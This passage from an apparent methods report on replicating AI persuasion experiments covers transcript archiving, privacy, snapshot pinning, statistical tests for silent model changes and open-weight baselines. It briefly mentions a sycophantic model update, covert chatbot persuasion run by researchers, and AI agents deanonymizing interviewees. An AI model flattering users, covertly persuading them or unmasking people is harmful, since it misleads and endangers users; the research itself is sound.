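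Hölbling and colleagues couldn't establish whether the model accounted for the differences in results. On its own, the type of model didn't explain a significant share of them. When they added the topic and the format to the analysis, Claude models came out less persuasive than GPT-4 models, and GPT-4 models, oddly, came out less persuasive than the older GPT-3 family. They warn that an analysis with so many factors and so few effects may be fitting noise.

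The studies being compared make the problem worse. Every GPT-3 study showed people a single written message, and every Claude study used a conversation. Only GPT-4 was tested in both formats, but its conversations were all about politics and its messages were all about health. With data like these, no statistical adjustment can reliably separate the effect of the model from the effects of format and topic. Experiments that randomly assign people to one of several models provide better evidence.

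Costello's fourth experiment allows a rough estimate of how much effects vary between models. For Claude, Gemini and Grok, a standard random-effects calculation puts the standard deviation of the true effects at about 3 points, both for promoting conspiracy theories and for arguing against them. Three models are far too few for a precise estimate, but 3 points is small next to effects of around 20, which suggests that models that follow instructions don't differ greatly in how well they persuade. Adding GPT-5.2 to the models told to promote conspiracies raises the standard deviation to about 17 points, so the estimate for harmful persuasion depends almost entirely on whether the sample includes a model that refuses.

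## Archiving transcripts

A research team can store everything a closed model wrote to participants, even though it can't store the model itself. Whether that is enough for an exact replication depends mostly on whether participants could reply.

### Fixed text and live dialogue

If the model produced its text before the experiment began, the stored text is the whole treatment. Michaelov and colleagues warn that research on how a model behaves "expires" when the model is retired. This warning does not apply to the South Korean pension experiment, because its two portfolios were fixed.

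A transcript of a live dialogue preserves much less of the treatment. The model assigns a probability to each possible reply, given the conversation so far, but a three-round transcript records only one reply at each of three points in a single conversation. Suppose a participant doubted the moon landing because the flag seemed to wave, and the model explained that a rod along the top held it out. The transcript has no suitable reply for a new participant who doubts the landing because of radiation in space.

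### How much a fixed message can do

Live conversations were more persuasive than written messages in two of the British studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points further than messages by GPT-4o, which made them 41% more persuasive. For GPT-4.5, the gap was 3.60 points, or 52%.

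The models wrote the messages separately, and nobody in the study read a stored dialogue, so these figures don't measure how much influence is lost when a transcript is replayed. A 200-word message also contains much less information than a nine-minute conversation, which may explain some of the gap. A replayed dialogue would keep the conversation's information but would not be tailored to its new reader.

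Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, found a smaller gap for conspiracy beliefs. Compared with a chat about something else, a three-round dialogue with GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 13.1 points and a single message lowered it by 10.3. They estimate that the message kept 79% of the dialogue's effect (95% interval 58% to 101%). But GPT-5.2 wrote each message in answer to the reasons that participant had just given, so a stored message fits a new participant no better than a stored dialogue does.

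Two other experiments found little or no advantage for conversation. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, a Hebrew-language study from 2025, found that prewritten paragraphs and live discussion on Telegram shifted opinions to a similar degree. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) reports a trial with 915 American adults who had never been screened. A single AI message and a longer chatbot conversation both raised people's intention to take a stool test by about 13 points out of 100, although the conversation took three minutes longer. Perhaps people have fewer objections to a stool test than to a political proposal, so a chatbot has less to answer.

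A team can't tell in advance how much the effect it measures depends on live conversation, but it can find out by adding a fixed-message group while the model is still running. Another team can also give those same messages to new people in 2030, and if the effect is different, the change can't be due to the model.

### Checking and coding old conversations

Stored conversations let others check what the original researchers reported. For example, anyone who doubts the fact-checker's verdict in the 2024 conspiracy study can check other claims in the transcripts.

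They can also show what the treatment really was. In the first of their two new experiments, with 1,290 participants, Costello and colleagues compared the usual dialogue with seven variations. The usual dialogue lowered belief by 10.9 points. When they told GPT-4 to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. No other variation made a detectable difference, even one that halved the length of the replies, though the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points.

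The researchers then used other models to code the transcripts. Conversations under the "no facts" instruction contained an average of 0.7 specific empirical claims, compared with about 13 in the other conditions, so GPT-4 had largely followed the instruction. But it had also told many more stories and appealed to empathy more often. The instruction had therefore changed several things at once, which the researchers could not have learned from the belief ratings alone.

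Their second experiment used GPT-5.2. Under the same coding, specific empirical claims fell from 47% of all claims in the first experiment to 37%, while logical inferences rose from 4% to 16%. The participants and some procedures also differed, but the comparison can still help a team judge whether a successor model gives the same treatment. The GPT-4 snapshot from the first experiment is gone, so outsiders can make this comparison only because someone kept the transcripts.

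With a good archive, a team could test a successor model before recruiting anyone. The team could give the new model an old participant's stated reasons and compare its reply with the stored one. For later rounds, it could supply the old conversation up to that point and ask for the next reply. It couldn't continue the conversation from the new model's reply, because the participant's next message answered the old model.

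Researchers can also use old data to test new theories. Without running any model, Costello and colleagues used data from the 2024 study to test whether the dialogues work better on people who are willing to revise their beliefs in light of evidence. The effect was about 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation of this trait. The evidence is weak, since participants completed the questionnaire measuring the trait about twelve days after the conversation and a Bayesian test barely favoured either answer.

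### Rereading the conspiracy dialogues

The 2024 transcripts are public, with some personal information redacted, and researchers from another field have read them closely. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on their own analysis of why some participants resisted. Some participants attributed human failings to the chatbot, such as gullibility, and dismissed its arguments for that reason. One complained that it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows". This contradicts the usual assumption in chatbot research that people trust a machine more when they see it as human. Other participants were angry at having to argue with a computer.

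This adds to the original result, because an average fall in belief hides the people who came away annoyed. But it doesn't establish that seeing the chatbot as naive made people resist, since someone who has already decided not to change their mind may call the chatbot naive to end the argument.

Wardle and colleagues also noticed that the chatbot often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a counselling method, such as affirming what people said and reflecting it back to them. The researchers had given it one paragraph of instructions, which didn't name the method, and it produced about 1.4 million words. They can't tell from the transcripts whether the style came from that paragraph or from the model's training, because the transcripts cover only one set of instructions. To find out, someone would have to change the paragraph and run the same model again.

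*Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) independently examines the same method using new conversations. Costello's team had set up a public website where anyone could argue with the chatbot, and they gave Dollman the data. Of the visitors he analysed, 61% ended less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. There was no control group, so some of these changes might have happened without the chatbot. The visitors were also far from typical Americans, since 68% leaned Democratic and more of them had a doctorate than had stopped at high school. Dollman planned to classify the conversations themselves but had not yet done so.

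### Replaying or imitating a retired model

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tries to replicate the effect of one person's AI dialogue by showing it to new readers. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. A team could recruit people who believe a particular conspiracy theory and randomly assign them to read either a stored dialogue about it or one about cats and dogs. If the original experiment had randomly assigned people to two models, the team could also compare readers of the two sets of transcripts, even if both models had been retired years before.

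Such a study would measure the effect of reading someone else's argument. Readers might find the argument irrelevant, or be less defensive because the chatbot isn't contradicting them personally. Matching people by topic would be fairly easy, since 9/11 alone came up 2,910 times in Dollman's data, but matching them by their reasons for believing would be much harder.

A more ambitious plan is to train an open-weight model on the transcripts until it replies as the retired model did. No published persuasion experiment seems to have tried this either. In the closest work, Hackenburg and colleagues trained two Llama models on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from their first study. The trained models were 0.26 points more persuasive, which was not a significant gain, though the share of their claims that were accurate rose by 4.9 percentage points. The researchers were trying to make the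 models more persuasive, not to copy a particular model, so their result does not show whether a faithful copy is possible.

They had more success with a second method. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose among the Llama models' candidate replies. Choosing replies this way added 2.32 points. Stored dialogues evidently contain usable information about what persuades people, but a replicator needs a model exactly as persuasive as the old one, with the same faults.

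A team that trains a model to imitate the original could hold back some transcripts from training and check whether the imitation gives similar replies to the same messages. Similar replies wouldn't show that the imitation has the same effect on people. To test that convincingly, the team would have to randomly assign participants to the original or the imitation before the original is retired. Providers' terms may also restrict training other models on their models' output, so the team should check the terms before it starts.

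### What people disclose

Persuasion experiments collect political and personal information almost by design. Participants in the conspiracy studies explain their reasons for a belief, including any personal experiences behind it. Even the control conversations can be sensitive, since some are about participants' own medical care.

Transcripts from studies of companionship can contain very personal disclosures. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and 237 of them donated 4,664 chat sessions. Among the conversations in which people disclosed the most, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts.

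Removing names may not protect such people. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about AI at work, conducted by an AI interviewer, with some details redacted. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used AI models with web search on the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned a publication, and linked six of them to specific works. Some of these works were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

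*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports a second successful attack on the scientists' interviews, though its researchers were unsure of the true success rate. *AgentDoxx* (2026) covers all 1,250 interviews, and a first pass pointed to a named individual in 61 of them. These names can't be checked against a list of the real interviewees because none is available, so some may be wrong, which could be unpleasant for people who never took part.

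Scientists who describe their own papers are unusually easy to identify. Someone who argues about the moon landing for eight minutes probably reveals much less, unless they mention a former employer or an event that few people witnessed. But the risk of identification grows with time, as Li points out, because search tools improve and more matching information goes online. A team can't recall a public file once others have copied it.

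Consent therefore has to cover the transcript, and it is fairer to ask separately about sharing it with other researchers and publishing it to everyone. Many people will say no. About a third of the visitors to the debunking website opted out of having their data used, and Dollman regrets that they may be the suspicious people a conspiracy researcher most wants to study. An archive containing only the transcripts of willing participants can give a misleading picture of the experiment. If those who refused still let the team use their ratings, the team can at least report whether the treatment had the same effect on them.

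### Redaction, restricted access and paraphrase

Redaction does more damage to a dialogue with a model than to an ordinary interview. If a participant mentions working at a particular hospital, the model may build its reply around that fact, so the team has to cut both passages. A later reader then can't judge how well the model tailored its argument, and the gaps would be distracting in a replay.

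Restricted access keeps the text intact but limits who can check it. Zhang and colleagues kept their donated chats on secure servers that only they could use, which is understandable given the contents, but outsiders must take the coding on trust. Wardle and colleagues suggest tiers of access. For instance, a team could publish the coded data and let approved researchers read the conversations under an agreement. This works only if someone is still available to approve requests in ten years.

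Paraphrasing a transcript keeps the gist but loses the original wording. Zhang and colleagues paraphrased the examples in their paper with a Llama model on their own machines, which is a sensible way to quote vulnerable people. Replacing the whole archive with paraphrases would make it close to useless for studying persuasion, because a paraphrase can change the number of claims, the tone and the length of a reply. Researchers who coded the paraphrases would partly be studying the model that wrote them.

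For most persuasion experiments, the best compromise is probably to archive the full text under restricted access and publish conversations only from participants who agreed to it, after someone has read their messages for identifying details.

### What to keep

An archive should let a later team reconstruct everything that passed between the participant, the software and the model.

| Record | Use |
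|---|---|
| Every message in full, as the participant saw it | Checking, coding and replaying the conversation |
| The time of each message | Finding conversations that took place during a model update |
| The system prompt, and any other hidden text in each request | Giving another model the same instructions |
| The model name requested, and any name the provider returned | Distinguishing snapshots and noticing redirected requests |
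| Refusals, error messages and repeated requests | Counting people who did not get the intended treatment |
| Replies that the software generated but did not show | Studying how the software chose between replies |
| A random code linking the transcript to the person's group and ratings | Relating what the model wrote to what the person came to believe |

If its transcripts had timestamps, a team whose study overlapped with the sycophantic update of April 2025 could exclude the conversations from those days and check whether its result changed.

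Failed requests are worth archiving because they can explain why people drop out of a study. In the GPT-5.2 experiment by Costello and colleagues, 5.1% of people assigned to the dialogue dropped out before the final rating, compared with 0.8% of those who read a single message. The effect held even when the team assumed that no dropout had changed their mind. When dropout is heavier, a later analyst needs to know whether people quit because the chatbot irritated them or because the connection failed.

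Vilhuber checks economists' code and data as a data editor for a learned society. In *Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World*, he recommends keeping prompts, intermediate responses, settings and logs of when each step ran. Because people can edit logs, he suggests computing a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A team that publishes the hash when data collection ends can later prove that it hasn't changed the transcripts since, even if they are confidential.

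Storing transcripts is the easy part of archiving them. The 1.4 million words the chatbot wrote in the conspiracy study would take up less than ten megabytes as plain text. Vilhuber prefers academic repositories such as Zenodo and Dataverse to Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and data. Unlike Hugging Face, these repositories make formal commitments to preserve what they hold.

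## Pinning a model snapshot

Archived transcripts are more useful if they all come from the same version of the model. Researchers can try to ensure this by pinning the model, which means requesting one dated snapshot by its full name throughout the study. Pinning works only if the provider doesn't change the snapshot, so researchers also need to check that its behaviour stays the same.

### How to pin a model

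Pinning a snapshot starts with requesting it by its full name rather than an alias. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* lists gpt-4o as an alias for gpt-4o-2024-08-06, even though a newer snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-11-20, exists. A team that wants the August snapshot should request gpt-4o-2024-08-06, because OpenAI can point the alias to a different snapshot.

In the forum thread *Does choosing GPT4o as a model for an Open AI assistant*, a user recalls that OpenAI took over a month to switch the gpt-4o alias to the August snapshot. It can be hard to find out afterwards when an alias moved. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, someone asked when gpt-4o had started pointing to the August snapshot, but the reply listed the current pairs of names and didn't give the date of the switch.

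Some models have no dated name to request. For example, the alias chatgpt-4o-latest points to the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT-4o* page describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version, but the only snapshot it lists for this alias is the alias itself. Researchers could therefore request the model most people were using but couldn't pin a version of it.

This now affects more than the chat models. OpenAI's list of API names has dated names up to gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, but only undated names for the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives gpt-6-astra as that model's only snapshot. The name may refer to one fixed version, but the September repair of GPT-6 Sol and Luna shows that an undated name can refer to two versions that behave differently.

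The second step is to send the same settings with every request, including the system prompt, the maximum reply length and whether the model can search the web. It is best to leave web search off unless the study is about it, because the web will change during the fieldwork. Researchers should also set the temperature if the model allows it. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature or a custom top_p, a setting that limits the model's choice to the most probable words. Its users can still choose a reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before replying.

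The team should keep the system prompt in its own code, because a provider may close the service that stores it. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its reusable prompt storage and told developers to move the text into their applications.

Third, the program should log the model name that the provider returns with each reply. If the name differs from the pinned one, the program can stop before the participant sees the reply. OpenAI has also returned a "system fingerprint" with some replies, which is a code for the server configuration that produced them and is worth logging too. But the team can't verify the returned name, and it can stay the same when the provider repairs the model or changes a filter. The program can also check OpenAI's list of models every day for a shutdown date, so that the team learns of a planned retirement in advance.

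Finally, participants should use a chat box the researchers have built, rather than the provider's consumer app. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mention three incidents in 2025 in which the Grok chatbot on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt. Its developers blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A study using the model through the API would probably have avoided all three.

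### What pinning secures

Pinning a snapshot keeps the model the same throughout the fieldwork, as long as the provider keeps its promise not to change it. The best evidence that providers do so comes from the same research by Chauvin and colleagues, who sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints (each is one model as served by one provider) for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 showed no change between June and December 2025, while Microsoft's Azure service had one change in the model it offered as gpt-4o.

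Chauvin and colleagues watched OpenAI's endpoints for a combined 6.9 years and saw no changes. At the average rate for all providers, 0.86 changes a year, there would have been about six, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 0.3%. OpenAI's models therefore seem to have been steadier than most. The result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.43 changes a year, which would mean a 3% risk of a change during a 28-day study. Both calculations assume that changes are independent, though one alteration to OpenAI's servers could affect many endpoints at once.

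The user who recalled the alias switch also claimed that OpenAI keeps altering old snapshots, and does so more than Azure. The measurements suggest the opposite, but they cover a later period, and Azure's undated name may have been switched to a new snapshot.

Pinning a snapshot doesn't secure access after the model is shut down, and it doesn't guarantee that identical requests will get identical replies. When Sarkar repeated identical requests to open models, only 28% of the model and prompt combinations gave the same set of elements every time. Replies can vary even at a temperature of zero because providers process different customers' requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly change the model's scores for each candidate word.

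The filters, servers and software around a pinned model can also change. Michaelov and colleagues note that providers rarely disclose their hardware or whether they have quantized a model (stored its weights less precisely to save memory). *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes infrastructure bugs in 2025 that made Claude's replies worse. The bugs went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Researchers who had pinned that model could have collected a whole study's data while the bugs were present.

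### How to tell whether a model has moved

A team can save a model's replies to some test prompts before the fieldwork, send the same prompts again later, and compare the two sets. Since replies vary by chance even when the model hasn't changed, the comparison has to be statistical.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) ask whether two sets of replies came from the same model. Their preferred test lines up two replies and counts the positions where the characters match. If the two sets came from the same model, replies from different sets should match about as often as replies from the same set. Researchers can shuffle the replies between the sets many times and recalculate the gap each time to see how large a gap chance alone could produce.

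With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration about three times in four (median power 77.4%). Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. A closed model has no published weights, so the test has to compare its current replies with an earlier sample from the same API.

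Later tests cost less and detect smaller changes. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one that requires a trusted copy of the model, so it suits open-weight models. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) sent only the letter "x" and asked for one token in return, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave those tokens, and they contain much more information than the returned token.

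To measure sensitivity, they slightly altered five open models and calculated how often each test ranked an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one. Their method scored 0.915 and Gao's scored 0.670, where guessing would score 0.5. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year instead of $146. But the method works only if the API returns log probabilities, and GPT-6 Astra's doesn't.

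The 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only the text of the reply, but it requires a temperature at or near zero. It looks for prompts where two possible first tokens are tied, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, and one of the two answers then practically disappears. At a temperature of 0.001, for instance, raising one token's score by 0.01 makes it about 22,000 times as likely as the other (exp(0.01/0.001)).

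This method scored 0.9 in a similar test with three replies to each of five such prompts. In a 23-day trial, it found lasting changes on 8 of 53 commercial endpoints. One change coincided with a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

### A test that needs only text

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that also works when a model has a fixed temperature and returns no log probabilities. It is meant to catch resellers that charge for one model and secretly supply a cheaper one, but researchers can also use it to compare a model with an earlier version of itself.

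The test uses five prompts that ask the model to choose from a short list, such as colours, letters or numbers. Models choose some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. Miao and colleagues collected 1,000 replies per prompt as a reference, then 50 new replies per prompt for every check.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, a model asked to pick a colour chose red 600 times, blue 300 times and green 100 times in the reference set. In today's 50 replies, it chooses red 18 times, blue 22 times and green 10 times. The test pools the two sets to work out how many of each colour to expect if nothing has changed, which for today's replies is 29.4, 15.3 and 5.2. It then calculates

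χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

over the three colours in both sets. The answer is 12.2, and with three colours a value at least that large would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time (*p* = 0.002).

The other four prompts give their own *p*-values, and the test combines all five as follows:

*T* = the average of tan[π(0.5 − *p*)], and combined *p* = 0.5 − arctan(*T*)/π.

A very small *p* produces a huge tangent, so one revealing prompt can outweigh several uninformative ones. If the other four *p*-values in this example were all 0.5, the combined *p* would be 0.011.

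Miao and colleagues tried the test on 16 models, substituting each one for every other. For the four models they examined most closely, more than 99.5% of the verdicts were correct. Each check cost between $0.003 and $0.048, depending on the model.

However, that accuracy is a poor measure of false alarms, because only one of the 16 models in each comparison was the right one. A test that raised a false alarm 5% of the time would lose only 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. The substitutions also replaced one model entirely with another. Some of the swapped models were closely related, such as GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, but an update to a single snapshot could be even subtler.

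The test can be very sensitive to instructions. When Miao and colleagues kept the same model but added even a short, neutral system prompt or modestly changed the settings, some models often failed the check. This sensitivity is mostly an advantage for a persuasion experiment, because the team also wants to detect hidden instructions, but it is a drawback for anyone who only wants to know whether the weights are the same. A failed check can't show whether the weights, the instructions or something else changed.

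### Test prompts in a 28-day study

Suppose a team plans to study 1,000 participants over 28 days, using a pinned model and Miao's test. Before recruiting anyone, it collects 1,000 replies to each of the five prompts, spread over several days and times of day. It also runs a few practice checks to see whether an unchanged model passes. During the study, it sends 250 test requests each day, using the study's account and settings. It runs a last check after the final participant. For the most expensive of the four models, all this testing would cost less than $3.

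The team then has to decide when to raise an alarm. With the usual threshold of *p* = 0.05, an unchanged model would have about a 76% chance of failing at least once in 28 checks. A better rule is to treat a *p* below 0.01 as a warning, immediately collect another 250 replies, and raise the alarm only if those also give a *p* below 0.01. If the two checks were independent, the chance of a false alarm during the whole study would be about 0.3%, but they share a reference set, so the true chance is somewhat higher. The stricter threshold shouldn't miss many complete swaps, since even the hardest swap to detect in Miao's experiments gave an average *p* of about 0.005.

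Choosing colours has little to do with persuasion, so the team should also test the model on the study's own task. A new filter for conspiracy theories could change the study's conversations without affecting the replies to any of the five prompts. Each week, the team could send the model 25 stored opening messages from a pilot study, ten times each, with the study's system prompt. It could then compare the replies using Gao's test and count refusals and factual claims.

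Suppose the model passes on day 16, after 600 people have taken part, and fails both checks on day 17. The team should pause recruitment, look for an announcement and ask the provider what happened. It should keep everyone's data. People who took part before the day-16 check probably had the original version, but the team should mark the version as uncertain for anyone who took part between the day-16 and day-17 checks. If the model passes again the next day, the cause may have been a temporary fault, and the team can resume.

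If the change lasts, the team can stop early or carry on and analyse the two periods separately. Stopping after 600 of 1,000 planned participants, for example, might only raise the standard error from 1.5 points to about 1.9. If the team instead ran the other 400 on the changed model, the standard error of the difference between the periods would be about 3.1 points. Even a 5-point change in persuasiveness would usually not be statistically significant, so the lack of a significant difference would be a poor reason to pool the data. The simplest rule is to make the data from before the change the main result. The team should write this rule down before the study starts so that the choice doesn't depend on which result it prefers.

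### Is a pinned model still the one people use?

A pinned model can poorly represent the product the public is using. Hackenburg's experiment showed that in April 2025, a team that had pinned the August 2024 version of GPT-4o would have measured an effect about 3 points smaller than with the version from ChatGPT. The age gap can still be large. A team that insists on a dated OpenAI name from the list above would now have to use a GPT-5.5 snapshot from April 2026, while chat-latest has followed ChatGPT's newer models.

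This objection is serious for studies that claim to measure a current product. It matters much less for studies of whether facts make an argument more persuasive, because a stable model is more useful there than a new one.

Using an alias wouldn't fully solve the problem either. Requesting chat-latest gives researchers the model used in ChatGPT, but without the app's memory or hidden instructions. The alias is also updated so often that the public will probably be using a different version by the time the study appears.

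A team that wants both stability and relevance can randomly assign some participants to a pinned snapshot and others to the chat alias during the same weeks, and run daily test prompts on both. The difference between the groups shows how far the pinned model's result carries over to the newer model, though not to the whole app. If the alias switches to another model during the study, the test prompts should show roughly when, and the pinned group is a stable comparison before and after the switch. Dividing the participants makes each estimate less precise, so this design needs a larger sample.

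## Adding an open-weight baseline

Researchers can run an open-weight model for as long as they keep its files, but they lose access to a pinned snapshot when its provider retires it. Some researchers therefore want science to use open-weight models wherever possible. A milder proposal is to keep the closed model in the experiment and add an open-weight baseline, a group of participants who talk to a stored open-weight model. Later teams can then rerun that part of the experiment.

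### The case against closed models

Michaelov and colleagues make the most detailed case for using open models. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. To draw general conclusions about a model, researchers need to know that the same name will get them the same model next time.
2. They also need to know whether an output came from the model itself or from the prompts, filters and search tools around it.
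3. They need whatever information their question requires, such as the probabilities of words the model didn't choose.
4. Closed models don't meet these needs. Open-weight models can meet the needs for stability and attribution, and usually the need for information.

They conclude that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates, compares or explains models. They advise researchers to use an open-weight model whenever possible, and reviewers to reject papers that draw unjustified conclusions from closed models.

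Model stability matters for persuasion experiments, since two versions of GPT-4o differed by about 3 points. Downloaded weights stay the same, although the developer can still replace or remove the files online. Michaelov and colleagues therefore suggest recording when and where the team downloaded the model and, if the licence allows, storing a copy that others can use.

Attribution matters much more if researchers want to know why one model persuades better than another than if they only want to know what a product does to people, because the product includes its filters and hidden instructions. In their first study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave ten Llama and Qwen models (0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters) the same conversational training on 100,000 example dialogues. Across all the models they trained this way, each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 1.83 points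 more persuasion (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, the increase was 0.32 points (95% interval −1.18 to 1.85). The researchers couldn't separate the effect of those models' size from that of each company's training.

The lack of information about a closed model's internals is a smaller problem for most persuasion experiments because participants see only the model's text. It rules out closed models only for some designs, such as experiments that alter a model's internal activity.

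McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, likewise urge psychologists to put open models first and to standardise how they report their methods. The same four researchers led a workshop on using models to analyse text, *Ethical and Reproducible use of Large Language Models for Data Analysis* (2026), at the social psychology conference SPSP. If an open model sorts texts as accurately as a closed one, researchers lose little by switching. In a persuasion experiment, though, the model delivers the treatment, so switching models can change what the experiment tests.

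### The products people use

The main objection is that studies of influence are usually about the products people use. If a regulator wants to know how ChatGPT affects its users, an experiment with Llama in a researcher's chat box doesn't measure that.

Michaelov and colleagues largely accept this. They say that researchers who study AI's effects on people should generally use deployed systems and explain why. They cite the 2024 conspiracy study as one example of valuable insights from work on closed models. Their proposed checklist includes a question about whether the system is stable and available to others, but authors may answer "no" if they are studying how people interact with a widely used product and justify the choice.

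This mostly settles the disagreement about whether Costello and colleagues should have used GPT-4 Turbo. The remaining question is whether a team that uses a closed model should also include an open one that later researchers can run again. The objection is a good reason to include the closed model, but not to leave out the open one. A team that wants to track how influence changes between generations of models needs both the current product and a model that stays the same.

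Open-weight models are also products in their own right. Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026) reports that the five most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, were all open in August 2026. *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026) argues that researchers who test only a model like GPT-5.2 miss much of the variety in AI systems. That's fair, but OpenRouter's figures mainly describe people and companies who choose a model for their software, often to save money, and don't show which chatbots the public talks to about politics or personal matters such as divorce.

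An older open model can also stay in use after its developer releases a better one. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found this for several DeepSeek and Qwen models in late 2025, using request records from AI Ping, the service they work for. People may therefore keep using a baseline model for some time, though probably not for ten years.

A study's realism depends on more than the choice of model. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot platform with web search and voice. It let 3,160 American voters use either DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, or Claude Sonnet 5. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers told the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight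 weeks, this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved other participants' opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

In a separate pilot experiment, one open conversation moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. The estimated effect was therefore about 50% larger with Claude, but about ten times larger in a dedicated conversation than with occasional remarks. The regulator could learn more about everyday influence from a field experiment with an open-weight model than from a ten-minute survey experiment with the latest closed one.

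### A month with Llama

One large study of influence and reliance, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used an open-weight model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, for all of its conversations. The researchers made five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, using a steering vector. This is a pattern of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity to make its replies warmer, or subtracted to make them colder. A separate test with 297 people confirmed that perceived warmth rose steadily with the strength of the vector and that the replies did not become less coherent.

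The researchers then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation. People who spent the month with a warm version reported more sadness when their conversations ended than people with a cold one, by 6.0 points on a 100-point scale.

The method required access to the weights, so the researchers had to use a model far smaller than the most advanced closed ones. To show roughly where commercial chatbots fall within the range the experiment covered, they gave 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 the same test prompts and scored the warmth of the replies. On a scale where 0 is ordinary Llama and 1 is the warmest version, the median model from 2025 scored 0.28.

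Another team could repeat the whole experiment in 2030 with the stored weights, the vector and the software that managed the chatbot's memory. Scoring the chatbots of 2030 on the same scale would be harder, because GPT-4.1 did the original scoring and OpenAI will shut that model down in January 2027. The team would have to score both the old and new replies with a different model.

### How a common arm works

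To add a baseline, a team randomly assigns people to the closed model, a stored open-weight model or a control conversation. Years later, another team assigns new people to a newer closed model, the same open-weight model or the same control conversation. If both teams run the open-weight model identically, any change in its effect must come from differences in the people or the period, or from chance.

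The baseline measures how easily a particular model can persuade participants. The control group can't provide this information because it only measures how much ratings change when nobody argues with the participants.

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o already serves as something like a common arm in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. It appeared in all three of their studies and had nearly the same effect each time. Nobody will be able to extend that comparison after OpenAI retires the snapshot in January 2027.

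The Llama and Qwen models from the same project could serve as a baseline for much longer. For example, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, once trained for conversation, moved opinion by about 6 points. That effect is large enough to show a rise or a fall, and the model is small enough to run on one good graphics card. Since the researchers trained these models in the same way, a later team could also use a small one and a large one to check whether their persuasive effects had changed by the same amount. The team would need the trained weights as well as the training recipe, because repeating it could produce a slightly different model.

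Other recent experiments have arms that could serve as baselines. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes an experiment on political and other attitudes with six models, two of them open-weight (Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1). Two of the five chatbots in the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues used the open-weight models DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 235B. These arms can be rerun after the closed models in the same experiments are retired, as long as someone has kept the right weights, instructions and software.

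If many teams used the same baseline, their studies would also be easier to compare. The meta-analysis of AI and human persuasion, for example, couldn't separate the effect of the model from that of the format. If every study it covered had included the same open model, the results for that model would have shown how much the format, topic and participants mattered.

### A worked example

In wave 1 of a hypothetical study, a team measures the effects of a closed model and an open-weight baseline, each compared with a control group. By wave 2, the provider has retired the closed model, so the team tests its successor alongside the same baseline.

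| Arm | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model (old, then successor) | 8.6 pp | 11.8 pp | +3.2 |
| Open-weight baseline | 6.0 pp | 7.0 pp | +1.0 |
| Closed model minus baseline | 2.6 pp | 4.8 pp | +2.2 |

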